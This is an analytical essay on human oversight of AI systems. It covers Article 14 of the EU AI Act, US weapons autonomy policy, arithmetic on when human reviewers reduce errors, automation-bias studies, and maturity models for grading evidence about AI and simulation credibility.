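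| Controllability | Someone is able to monitor the system and correct or stop it | The system carries on |
| Approval | Each output takes effect only when a person accepts it | Nothing happens |
| Supervision | The system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it | The system carries on |
| Command over use | A person or institution decides whether, where and for what the system runs | The last decision stands |

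Controllability is a property of the system, while the other three describe what people do. A system can therefore be controllable even when no one is controlling it.

When staff are overloaded, requiring human approval causes delays, while supervision lets errors through. If a radiologist must approve every reading by a fracture detector, patients face long waits on a busy night. If the readings take effect unless the radiologist objects, some patients go home with fractures that the detector missed and no radiologist checked for. The better default depends on whether delay or a wrong decision does more harm.

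*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the confusion to the word "loop". Someone whose colleagues keep them in the loop receives information but doesn't normally have to do anything. In the control loop of a remotely operated robot, the operator receives sensor readings and sends back instructions. The paper argues that the AI systems now making decisions about people rarely have this return path for instructions. In an emergency call centre, a manager who watches the software's rankings on a dashboard is in the loop only in the first sense. A call-taker who can change the order of the queue has some control over the system.

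Control over how an AI system is used can work even when nobody could intervene in time. California's Department of Motor Vehicles could not have steered a Waymo away from a road crew, but by barring the cars from freeways, it removed them from every freeway closure at once.

### What the definitions and rules require

ISO and IEC list controllability as one characteristic among many, and allow a machine to intervene in a system's operation. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in defence and intelligence, defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A stop button does not meet this definition if nobody can tell when to press it. Slingerland and Perry add that designers must plan how a system will stop, so that interrupting it doesn't disrupt other systems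 that depend on its output.

NIST leaves the form of oversight to each organisation. In its 2023 framework, it recognises arrangements from fully manual to fully autonomous and asks organisations to define and document people's roles. As elsewhere in the framework, it sets no threshold for whether an arrangement is good enough.

#### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is more specific. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

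- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or bring the system to a safe halt, for example with a stop button

The Article lists these abilities but sets no minimum for how often people must use them successfully. A call-taker who could override a ranking but never did would satisfy most of the list. The Act separately requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

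For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 also requires at least two people to separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each reviewer catches 60% of false matches and wrongly rejects 2% of true ones, and their errors are independent, only 16% of false matches get past both reviewers, but the pair reject almost 4% of true matches. If both reviewers see the same high similarity score, it may sway them both, and the second check then adds much less.

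#### The draft European standard

European standards bodies are drafting a standard, prEN 18229-3, to turn Article 14 into detailed requirements. According to StandICT.eu's summary of the project, *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard is intended mainly for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service.

The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, shows which problems it addresses. It begins with risk scenarios and the time available to react, and has a separate clause for cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. It then divides oversight measures into three categories:

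- **Retrospective review**, in which people examine outputs afterwards. This can correct a wrongly refused benefit but not a fatal dose.
- **Alert-triggered intervention**, in which a person steps in after a warning. It depends on the alert as much as on the person.
- **Continuous monitoring**, in which a person watches throughout. It depends on attention, which fades when errors are rare.

Other clauses cover overloaded overseers, testing for automation bias, and limits on how much risk a provider may leave to its customers' own oversight measures. The draft also treats disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it, and moving the system to a safe state as separate functions. The distinction is useful because a doctor can simply disregard a diagnosis, while reversing an automatic money transfer requires a way to get the money back. For remote biometric identification, the draft covers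 the independence and competence of reviewers, and technical means of preventing the use of unreviewed identifications.

DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. Its requirements may change before the standard is final. The clause on testing for automation bias would be the most valuable to keep, since Article 14 requires only that overseers be aware of the problem.

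#### Directive 3000.09

US policy on autonomous weapons uses a vaguer standard. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It distinguishes three kinds of weapon:

- A **semi-autonomous** weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a particular formation of tanks, but "any tank of this model" is too general.
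- An **autonomous** weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An **operator-supervised** autonomous weapon does the same, but lets an operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

The directive therefore does not require a person to approve each target. With a fully autonomous weapon, people exercise judgement mainly when they decide to activate it for a certain mission, place and time. If the weapon cannot complete an engagement within those limits, it must end the engagement or ask the operator for more input. The directive subjects some weapons to an extra review, but as Lawfare points out, many people, including some inside the department, wrongly believe that it bans them.

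Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive doesn't make clear what an "appropriate level" of judgement is or who decides. The first objection is stronger, because the directive provides no test for what is appropriate in each case. A 2018 US government paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, defends "appropriate" as "a flexible term" because no fixed level suits every case, which is true, but a flexible term still needs such a test. The directive does specify who decides for the weapons it sends for review. Three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. At the second stage, they must verify that the weapon's controls and operator training have been shown to allow appropriate judgement. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review when the military need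 is urgent.

Some supervised weapons are exempt from this review, including those that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. They may engage only equipment, not people. These attacks also give a supervisor the least time to intervene. If ten drones approach at 250 metres per second and the defenders detect them 3 kilometres away, the supervisor has 12 seconds, or 1.2 seconds per drone. The exemption may still be sensible, because waiting for approval could get everyone on board killed. But the supervisor adds little protection against a mistaken engagement, so the justification for the weapon has to depend on how well it distinguishes drones from other aircraft.

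On 5 June 2026 the White House ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The order came as the Pentagon was pushing to use AI in large operations such as those in Venezuela and Iran, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The department does not appear to have published a new version since.

Congress has also considered making the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" more precise. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June. The bill would keep the phrase but require that operators can supervise a system, intervene in or end its operation, and fall back on manual control. It would also require records of how the system selected its targets, and forbid using AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The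 Pentagon's testing office would have to check that autonomous weapons work as expected, but the department had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Liang considered the bill's prospects in the full Congress uncertain.

The June memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which US forces depend, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This followed a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Liang describes the Pentagon's response as unprecedented coercion of a prominent US technology firm. Commanders have good reason to prevent suppliers from being able to switch off a system during a battle, but the memorandum also removes a check from outside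 the chain of command, which makes the checks within it more important.

### The argument that oversight makes a system safe

Behind most of these requirements is a simple argument. AI systems make errors, a person can correct them, and so a system with a person overseeing it is safer than the system alone. The conclusion follows only if four further things are true:

1. The person notices the errors.
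2. The person has time to act.
3. The person has the authority to act.
4. When the person overrides the system, the person is right more often than the system.

The last premise is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer checks every decision, catches 60% of the errors and overturns only 2% of the correct outputs. The reviewer corrects 60 errors and misses 40. But 2% of the 9,900 correct outputs is 198, so the total after the review is

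40 + 198 = 238 errors.

The reviewer has caught most of the system's mistakes but more than doubled the number of errors, because only 60 of the 258 overrides (23%) were right. On a yes-or-no task, a reviewer reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right.

In general, if the system is wrong in a share e of cases, and the reviewer catches a share c of the errors and overturns a share f of the correct outputs, the review reduces errors when

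c × e > f × (1 − e).

Here f would have to be below about 0.6%. The same reviewer can therefore be a great help to a poor system and a hindrance to a good one:

| System's errors in 10,000 | Errors caught | New errors | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 180 | 580 |
| 100 | 60 | 198 | 238 |
| 10 | 6 | 200 | 204 |

The break-even point for this reviewer is about 323 errors in 10,000.

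#### When more errors do less harm

Counting errors assumes that they all matter equally. Suppose the decisions are about whether emergency calls are life-threatening, and half of the system's 100 errors are missed emergencies. If a missed emergency is again 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the system alone does 50 × 99 + 50 = 5,000 units of harm. Suppose the reviewer catches 60% of each kind of error, and all 198 new errors are false alarms, because the reviewer is cautious and only ever overturns a correct "can wait". The harm falls to

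20 × 99 + 20 + 198 = 2,198,

less than half of what it was, even though the number of errors has more than doubled. But if 29 of the 198 new errors were missed emergencies, the review would do slightly more harm than good.

An emergency centre could get most of this benefit by letting reviewers raise a call's priority but not lower it. However, each call that moves up the queue pushes others down, and a reviewer who raised every call would leave the order unchanged.

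#### Time and authority

Reviewing 10,000 decisions at 30 seconds each takes about 83 hours. If 100 of them are wrong, the reviewer meets an error on average once every 50 minutes. Few people stay alert under those conditions. A manager who needs faster reviews can cut the time to five seconds per decision, and the organisation can still say that a person checks every one.

People can have little practical authority to override an AI system even when the rules allow it. Suppose a nurse may override a sepsis tool but has to justify each override in writing, while following the tool requires no explanation. If the nurse overrides a warning and the patient deteriorates, the hospital will ask why. The nurse therefore has a strong incentive to agree with the tool, despite being allowed to override it.

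#### Reviewing fewer cases

Sending people only the doubtful cases, like the dosing questions that went to a pharmacist, can leave fewer errors than having them review everything. Suppose the 500 decisions with the lowest confidence scores contain 70 of the 100 errors. If the reviewer from the earlier example checks only those, they correct 42 errors and overturn about 9 of the 430 correct outputs. That leaves 67 errors, compared with 238 after reviewing everything and 100 after reviewing nothing. The work takes about four hours instead of 83.

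The gain depends on how informative the confidence scores are, and 30 errors still go through without any review.

### What experiments have found

People miss errors they could have seen. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, those students missed it 41% of the time, although the gauges showed it. Students without the aid missed 3% of the same events.

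Professional experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, but not enough to make them reliable. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists on mammograms that came with a suggested rating, supposedly from AI. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. These results suggest that it is optimistic to assume a reviewer will catch 60% of errors, although choosing among several ratings is harder than answering yes or no.

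Training may not be enough to prevent automation bias, although Article 14's emphasis on awareness rests on the assumption that it helps. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a small trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with a language model's advice. Those who received sound advice throughout scored 84.9%, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. The trial shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable to bad advice, but not how much worse untrained doctors would have done, because it included none.

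#### Combinations of people and AI

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 and is now partly out of date. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came in decision-making tasks, and results were better for creating content. Combinations tended to do worse than the AI alone where the AI was better than people, and to beat both where people were better than the AI.

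Wilson and colleagues call this last pattern counter-intuitive and suggest that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. The reviewer arithmetic makes the pattern less surprising, since a person who overrides a good system mostly replaces right answers. The final result can still improve with a better model. In the table above, errors after review fall from 580 to 204 as the system improves, even though review does increasing damage relative to the system alone. Results would get worse in absolute terms only if reviewers became much less careful as the system improved, which is possible given the research on complacency.

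The meta-analysis has two other limits as evidence about oversight. In most of the experiments, a person made the decision with advice from AI, rather than watching a system that acts by itself. The meta-analysis also compares human-AI combinations with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, and an organisation may not know in advance which that will be. The combinations did better on average than people working alone.

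*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)* (Hernström et al., 2025) reports on a Swedish trial that divided mammogram reading between radiologists and AI. The trial included about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. In the other, AI scored the images, one radiologist read those with low scores, and two read those with high scores, guided by the AI's marks. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, with a similar rate of false alarms and 44% less reading. The radiologists still made the decisions, but the AI helped determine where they focused their attention. The trial had no group in which AI decided alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added to the AI.

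#### Losing the skill to intervene

Overseers may lose skill after they start working with AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot polyps. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

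The doctors were experienced, so inexperience does not explain the fall. But the researchers did not assign patients at random to the two periods, and other changes, such as a heavier workload or a different mix of patients, may account for part of it. If the effect is real, doctors become less able to notice what the AI has missed and to take over when it fails. A hospital that tested its overseers only when it introduced the system would miss this decline.

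US senators have a similar worry about soldiers. According to Liang, the Senate committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to assess how using AI affects "essential warfighter skills". Aircrew and doctors can keep some of their skills by regularly working without the system, but patients treated on those days would lose any benefit it brings.

### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) uses evidence of this kind to argue that these policies rest on an unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In passages that Wilson and colleagues quote, Green adds that the policies fail to help and also do harm. They "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government", because an agency that could not defend a flawed algorithm on its own can point to the official who checks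 it.

Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing" for the wider practice of mentioning a human to make a system look safe without showing what difference the human makes. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly their products are. Some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions "based solely on automated processing", which gives organisations a reason to include a person in the process and say little about what that person does. The American test for high-impact AI, which depends on whether an output is the "principal basis" for a decision, creates a similar incentive.

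Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* that people are more likely to trust an AI system if they hear that a human is involved. If the human corrects few errors, knowing a human is involved raises people's trust without making the system more trustworthy. For example, a caller who learns that a person checks the emergency queue can't tell whether that person has five seconds or five minutes for each call.

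#### Accountability and dignity

Defenders of oversight can accept all of this and still want a person involved. Teodorescu and colleagues note that human oversight can also serve dignity, legitimacy and accountability, none of which depends entirely on the error rate. Someone who loses custody of a child may reasonably want a judge to have considered the case, even if software would have been right slightly more often. The judge can listen to them, give reasons and answer for the decision.

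The reply is persuasive for some decisions but weak for others. A patient with a suspected fracture mostly wants the right diagnosis, and would be poorly served by a doctor who made it less accurate for the sake of the patient's dignity. For life-and-death uses, anyone who defends human oversight on grounds of dignity should say how many extra errors they would accept to keep it.

Accountability also requires that the people held responsible had real control over the outcome. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, as the crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The supervisor with 1.2 seconds per drone is in this position. If a weapon shoots down an airliner, blaming the supervisor would protect the people who decided that 1.2 seconds was enough. Responsibility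 should instead fall on whoever approved the weapon and whoever activated it, because they had real control.

#### Testing the overseer

A second reply is that organisations can design oversight well and test it like any other safeguard. Wilson and colleagues partly agree. They urge readers who see the phrase "human in the loop" to ask what effect the human has and whether there is evidence of it. They also propose studying how often people at work override AI or go along with it.

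An override rate means little by itself. A reviewer who overrides 1% of outputs may be correcting every error of a good system or changing right answers at random. Testers need the catch rate c and the wrong-override rate f separately, and they can measure both by planting errors:

1. They collect cases with known answers and insert wrong outputs into some of them.
2. They mix these cases into reviewers' ordinary work, with the usual time limits and interruptions, and with a safeguard that stops any planted error from reaching a patient or caller.
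3. They count how many planted errors the reviewers catch and how many correct outputs they overturn.
4. They put both figures into the formula, along with the system's own error rate and the harm that each kind of error does.

With 100 planted errors, a catch rate of 60% has a margin of about ten percentage points either way. Showing that the wrong-override rate is below 0.6% takes about 500 correct outputs with no wrong overrides. Both numbers are far smaller than the 300,000 trials needed to support a claim of 99.999% reliability. However, people find errors more easily when errors are common. If one case in six contains a planted error but only one real case in 100 does, the test will overstate how well reviewers catch real errors, so testers should spread the planted errors thinly over several months.

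The choice of measure matters too. Slingerland and Perry list a possible measure of how well users understand a system: the agreement between user and algorithm, divided by the time the user takes. It would be a perverse test of oversight, because a reviewer who accepted every output within a second would score very well.

Green proposes moving the burden of oversight from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public could review both. This makes command over use the most important form of oversight, since it is the only one in which people have months to examine the evidence. Under this proposal, an agency should not use a system that is too unreliable to run without reviewers if those reviewers can't catch its errors.

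## Grading the evidence with maturity models

An official who reviews the evidence for an AI system, as Green proposes, may have to read hundreds of pages of test reports. A maturity model condenses them into a table. Each row covers one kind of evidence, such as validation, and assessors assign it a level based on how thoroughly that evidence has been established.

The levels are mainly meant to grade how well people know a system's behaviour, rather than how good that behaviour is. Suppose one fracture detector found 80% of fractures when its developers tested it on 5,000 patients at many hospitals. Another found 19 of 20 in a quick trial at one hospital, so its true rate could plausibly be as low as 75%. The second detector may well be better, but the evidence for the first is more mature.

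### Sandia's model for physics simulations

Sandia built its Predictive Capability Maturity Model for computer simulations that solve the equations of physics. Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007), in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*, divide the evidence into six elements:

- **Representation and geometric fidelity:** how closely the simulated object matches the real one, down to gaps and fasteners
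- **Physics and material model fidelity:** how far the model relies on physics instead of curves fitted to data
- **Code verification:** whether bugs or faulty algorithms distort the results
- **Solution verification:** whether numerical errors or human mistakes distort them
- **Model validation:** how carefully anyone has compared the results with experiments
- **Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis:** how thoroughly analysts have traced what could make the results wrong, and which inputs matter most

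Assessors score each element from 0 to 3. Level 0 means the evidence is little more than an expert's judgement, while level 3 requires detailed evidence that independent reviewers have examined. The column headings match each level to a kind of decision, as the row for uncertainty shows.

| Level | Kind of decision | Evidence about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low consequence, little reliance on simulation | Judgement only; analysts run the simulation with fixed inputs |
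| 1 | Moderate consequence, some reliance | Analysts vary uncertain inputs but do not separate chance from ignorance; many strong assumptions |
| 2 | High consequence, high reliance | Analysts separate chance from ignorance and measure the effect of most inputs; some strong assumptions; some peer review |
| 3 | High consequence, decision based on the simulation | Analysts treat both comprehensively and also examine the choice of model; no significant assumptions; independent peer review |

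Suppose a simulation predicts that a bracket will break under a load of 50 kilonewtons. At level 0, engineers have only that number. At level 1, they vary the strength of the welds and the temperature, and find that the bracket could break anywhere between 38 and 62 kilonewtons. At level 2, they also know that most of this range comes from not knowing the temperature, which they could measure, and the rest from ordinary variation between welds, which they have to accept. At level 3, they also try alternative models of how the metal breaks, and outsiders review the work.

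Levels 2 and 3 both apply to high-consequence decisions, but level 3 is for decisions that depend more heavily on the simulation. Engineers who can also test the complete system may need only level 2, while those who have to certify it mainly from simulations need level 3.

Oberkampf and colleagues describe these levels as commonly appropriate but not compulsory, and let each project set its own requirements. In their example, a project scores 1, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 0 on the six elements but needs 2, 2, 1, 2, 2 and 3. The project's manager can see that more work is most needed on uncertainty, where the project scores 0 but needs 3.

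One element can also limit another. A simulation may agree with an experiment only because a bug happens to cancel out an error in the physics. Assessors therefore cannot score validation or uncertainty more than two levels above the weaker of the two verification scores:

validation ≤ min(code verification, solution verification) + 2.

If either verification score is 0, validation cannot reach 3, however closely the simulation matches the experiments.

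Oberkampf and colleagues advise against combining the scores, because averaging them would be like calculating the strength of a chain by averaging the strengths of its links. They expect managers to want a summary anyway, so they suggest always reporting the minimum, average and maximum together. For an imaginary system with four subsystems, these are 0, 1.1 and 2. The average alone would not show that some elements scored 0.

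They also found that users often assumed a higher score meant a more accurate prediction. If engineers begin to account for variation in the bracket's welds, the uncertainty score may rise from 0 to 1. This doesn't make the prediction more accurate, but whoever relies on it now knows one reason why it may be wrong.

### Adapting the model to machine learning

Sandia National Laboratories is adapting this approach to scientific machine learning, in which learned models replace or supplement physics simulations. Its *Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning* describes a project that assesses predictions for nuclear deterrence work, where experimental data is expensive and limited. Sandia News' *Ensure machine learning results are accurate* lists six adapted elements, shown here beside the closest original ones.

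| For simulations | For machine learning | Question for the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | Data representation | Is the data representative enough for training, testing and validation? |
| Physics and material model fidelity | Domain awareness | Which physical phenomena must the model preserve, and does it? |
| Code verification | Code correctness | Can anyone assure the quality of the software? |
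| Solution verification | Solution explainability | Can the model's customers get an explanation of its solutions? |
| Model validation | Validation | Do predictions agree with real data that developers kept out of training? |
| Uncertainty quantification | Uncertainty quantification | Which sources of uncertainty can people reduce, and which can't they? |

A learned model depends mainly on its data, whereas a simulation is built mostly from physics, and engineers use data to adjust or check it. Under the 2007 criteria, a model that consists entirely of statistical fits to data scores 0 for physics, so an ordinary neural network would score 0 however well it predicted. Domain awareness is a fairer test, since developers can check whether a network's predictions of heat flow conserve energy. But it is much less clear what a language model that answers questions would have to preserve.

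Acquesta considers validation and uncertainty quantification the easiest elements to transfer. Verification fits worst, because a learned model does not start from equations. Simulation engineers can run their code on a problem with a known exact answer and check that the error shrinks at the rate the mathematics predicts. With a common type of method, halving the grid spacing should cut the error to about a quarter, for example from 8% to 2%. If it falls only to 4%, the engineers have reason to look for a bug.

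Developers of a purely learned model usually have no exact answer to compare it with, and no similar rate at which its error should shrink as they enlarge the network. A theorem shows that a good neural network approximation exists for a very wide range of functions, but Acquesta points out that, in practice, training may get stuck on a worse one.

Explainability does not fill this gap. An explanation may reveal what a network relies on, but not whether training found the best network available. Acquesta's slightly different list of elements is better because it separates evaluating code and solutions from explainability, so readers can see that the first check is missing.

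Explanations also need grading. *A Framework for Evaluating the Maturity Level of Machine Learning Explanations* (Goode, Acquesta and colleagues, 2024) proposes levels that again depend on the consequences of the decision. At level 0, developers who use an opaque model need not say why a more complex model is better. At level 3, they must rigorously justify using the more complex model, assess explanations of both single outputs and the whole model, and have people outside their institution review the work. The justification requirement resembles Rudin's proposal that anyone introducing an opaque model should report how accurate readable models are.

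Goode and colleagues acknowledge that explainability has no agreed standards yet, so reviewers could disagree about what counts as rigorous. The levels were still provisional in March 2025. Goode and colleagues also explain that assessors using the original model check whether developers have met a requirement, not which method they used. This keeps a table usable as techniques change but leaves more to the assessor's judgement.

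A subcommittee of ASME, the American engineering society, is developing a credibility framework for machine learning, which may lead to a wider standard. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models*, a description of a conference session, raises the problem of making one framework broad enough for every field and still useful for a particular model. The original may also be narrower than it looks, since *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes it as applying mainly to three-dimensional models.

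### The Trust Calibration Maturity Model

Steinmetz and colleagues, who include researchers from Los Alamos as well as Sandia, designed a separate maturity model for AI systems in general. Assessors first identify the user and the target task, then score five dimensions from 1 to 4. In outline, the criteria are:

| Dimension | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance characterization | Unknown | Known on a similar task | Measured on the target task, with some estimate of uncertainty | Known in every relevant respect, including how well users do their own task |
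| Bias and robustness | Not measured | Main sources of bias known; at least one measure each of bias and robustness | Several measures on the target task; users know the biases and when to avoid the system | All known kinds measured, with estimates of the error from bias |
| Transparency | Link between inputs and outputs unknown; mechanism inaccessible | Users have a rough picture of how it works; anecdotal study of the mechanism | Users have a faithful but approximate picture; systematic study | Users have an accurate picture and know the reasons for outputs |
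| Safety and security | No guardrails; security ignored | Some protections, which users can't verify; third parties see inputs | Red teams test defences against misuse; only trusted parties see inputs | Defences stop even sophisticated misuse; trusted parties manage all known threats |
| Usability | No interface, or one for developers | Basic interface, with training or documentation | Established usability tests; comprehensive documentation | Interface adapts to each user |

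A system reaches a level only if it meets every criterion for that level. Assessors can note any criteria it meets for a higher level, but these don't change the score. Oberkampf and colleagues, by contrast, allow a score of 1.5 for a simulation that has partly reached level 2. The stricter rule prevents strengths on some criteria from hiding a failure on another, but it gives the same score to a system that narrowly misses a level and one that falls far short of it.

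#### ChatGPT and nuclear science

Steinmetz and colleagues first score ChatGPT running GPT-4 on answering nuclear science questions. They assume the user is an analyst who reads reports to assess whether a country is complying with nonproliferation agreements. GPT-4 has been superseded, so the scores do not apply to today's ChatGPT.

The model scored 2 for performance. It placed 32nd on ScienceQA, a general science test, and seventh on the LMSYS arena, a public ranking of chatbots, but neither covers the target task. It also gave users no measure of its uncertainty. NuclearQA, almost the only public set of nuclear science questions, contains just 100. Even answering all 100 correctly would show only that the model's error rate on similar questions was probably below 3%.

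Bias and robustness also scored 2, because researchers had studied them, but not on nuclear questions. Transparency scored 1. ChatGPT could explain an answer on request, but OpenAI kept the model's weights private, so outsiders couldn't use techniques that require access to them.

Safety and security scored 2. ChatGPT had guardrails, and OpenAI ran red-team tests before releasing new models but did not publish the explicit results. The analyst's questions also went to OpenAI and could reveal which country's reports had aroused suspicion. Usability scored 3, the highest of the five scores, for an intuitive interface, useful documentation, customisation and user feedback.

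A much more capable successor could get several of the same scores. If its maker kept the weights private, its transparency score would probably stay at 1. Its performance score would stay at 2 until someone tested it on nuclear science, even if all its answers were right.

#### PhaseNet and Italian earthquakes

The other example is PhaseNet, a neural network that picks out earthquake waves in ground-sensor recordings, which is the first step in identifying an earthquake. Steinmetz and colleagues score a group of PhaseNet models trained on Italian data, for analysts working on past recordings, not live monitoring.

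PhaseNet scored 3 for performance because its developers had tested it on data for the target task and estimated the uncertainty by comparing several models. Its recall was 0.80 ± 0.05, meaning it detected about 80% of the wave arrivals it should have. It would still have scored 3 if its recall had been 0.40 ± 0.05.

PhaseNet scored only 1 for bias and robustness. Its developers had identified sources of bias and measured bias in the data, but level 2 also requires measuring robustness, which they had not done. *Trust Maturity Model for AI Systems* (Steinmetz, 2024), an earlier draft, had seven dimensions, with separate rows for bias and robustness, and for safety and security. Under that version, PhaseNet could have received credit for the work on bias.

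Transparency scored 2, since experts can inspect the weights and training process and form a rough picture of the system by experiment. Safety and security scored 1 because the system had no guardrails and its developers had not considered security, although its public training data met a criterion for level 3. Usability also scored 1 because users need to know how to program in Python and PyTorch. An existing toolbox, SeisBench, could raise that score to 2.

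ChatGPT's scores add up to 10 and PhaseNet's to 8, even though only PhaseNet had been tested on its target task. PhaseNet's poor usability score matters little to a seismologist who writes Python every day, but an analyst of secret weapons programmes can't ignore a gap in security. The scores are therefore useful for comparing a system with what its task requires, but the totals are a poor guide to which system deserves more trust.

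### Problems with the scores

An expert who knows the system assigns the scores, and another expert might disagree. For example, level 2 for transparency requires only a rough mental picture and anecdotal study of the mechanism. Someone could argue that ChatGPT's users had gained both through years of experimenting with prompts, even though the model's weights are private. If two experts had an 80% chance of agreeing on each of the five dimensions, independently of the others, they would agree on all five only about a third of the time. Steinmetz and colleagues concede that the criteria are somewhat subjective because they have to suit many kinds of system. They recommend using the criteria to structure a conversation.

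Sandia's experience with the older model suggests that the disagreement can be serious. Hills, Witkowski and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a Fourth Generation Predictive Capability Maturity Model*, report that different teams interpreted the elements in significantly different ways. They rewrote the criteria, trained specialists to guide assessments, and tried the new version with four teams. The teams found that it improved communication, but consensus was still hard to reach, and some of the feedback was that the process was "too complicated, too subjective".

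Hills and colleagues therefore revised the tool to display low, middle and high scores when a team cannot agree. Users of the newer model could do the same. Because developers have a reason to score their own systems generously, users could also adopt the 2007 requirement for independent peer review at the highest level, which Steinmetz and colleagues do not include.

A bad system can also score well if people know exactly how bad it is. A hospital that diagnosed fractures by tossing a coin would have 50% accuracy for every group of patients, and everyone would understand how the method worked. It could score highly for performance, bias and transparency despite being useless. Steinmetz and colleagues accept this. They say a high performance score reflects confidence in what is known about the performance, and they intend users to see the scores together with the performance figures.

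This reply works only if users distinguish the two, which users of the older model often failed to do. Steinmetz and colleagues found their model "tremendously useful" in conversations, but they report no experiment on whether it improves users' trust. Researchers could adapt Jacovi and Miller's test by showing people two systems with the same maturity scores, one with good performance figures and one with bad. If people trusted both systems equally, the scores would be harmful.

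The five dimensions also differ in whether they measure the system itself or the evidence about it. A low performance score means that nobody knows how well the system works, while a low usability score usually means that the system is hard to use. The criteria for safety and security include both how well the system prevents misuse and how well anyone has tested it.

#### Deciding which level is enough

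No level in the newer model permits or forbids a particular use. The 2007 model gave some guidance through headings that linked levels to consequences. Hills and colleagues replaced those headings with plain level numbers after users objected to the grading implied by the word "maturity", and insisted that the goal had never been to "grade" simulations. Acquesta, Goode and colleagues brought the headings back in 2024 in their work on machine learning.

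Steinmetz and colleagues leave such headings out because different tasks have different needs. They describe level 4 as an aspiration for most systems and allow assessors to treat some criteria as vital and others as irrelevant. Developers and customers can agree on the levels they need, much as Swiler and Knupp, in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)*, base target levels on the intended application. This flexibility is sensible, since an airbag controller doesn't need an interface that adapts to each user. But it also lets an organisation that has already bought a system decide that whatever levels the system reached are enough.

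Oberkampf and colleagues score a simulation before setting the project's requirements so that the requirements cannot influence the scores, but the scores can then influence the requirements. For life-and-death uses, it would be safer if the people who accept the risk set the required levels before seeing any scores, and assessors who don't know those levels did the scoring.

#### The missing row for oversight

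Human oversight is not a separate dimension. Steinmetz and colleagues use a definition of trust that assumes a person makes the decision. Level 4 for performance requires testers to measure how well people do their task with the system, which could reveal a reviewer who worsens a good system's results. But a system can reach level 3 without any such test, and no level requires evidence that the person has the time and authority to overrule the system.

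One hospital might use a fracture detector to advise radiologists, while another lets it send patients home automatically. The detector could score 3 for performance at both. Steinmetz and colleagues accept that no single maturity model can suit every context, so the hospitals could add a row for oversight. The lowest level might require only that a person is present. The highest might require testers to have measured how many of the detector's errors that person catches, and how many of its correct outputs they overturn, during an ordinary night shift.

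## Who must prove trustworthiness, and by what means

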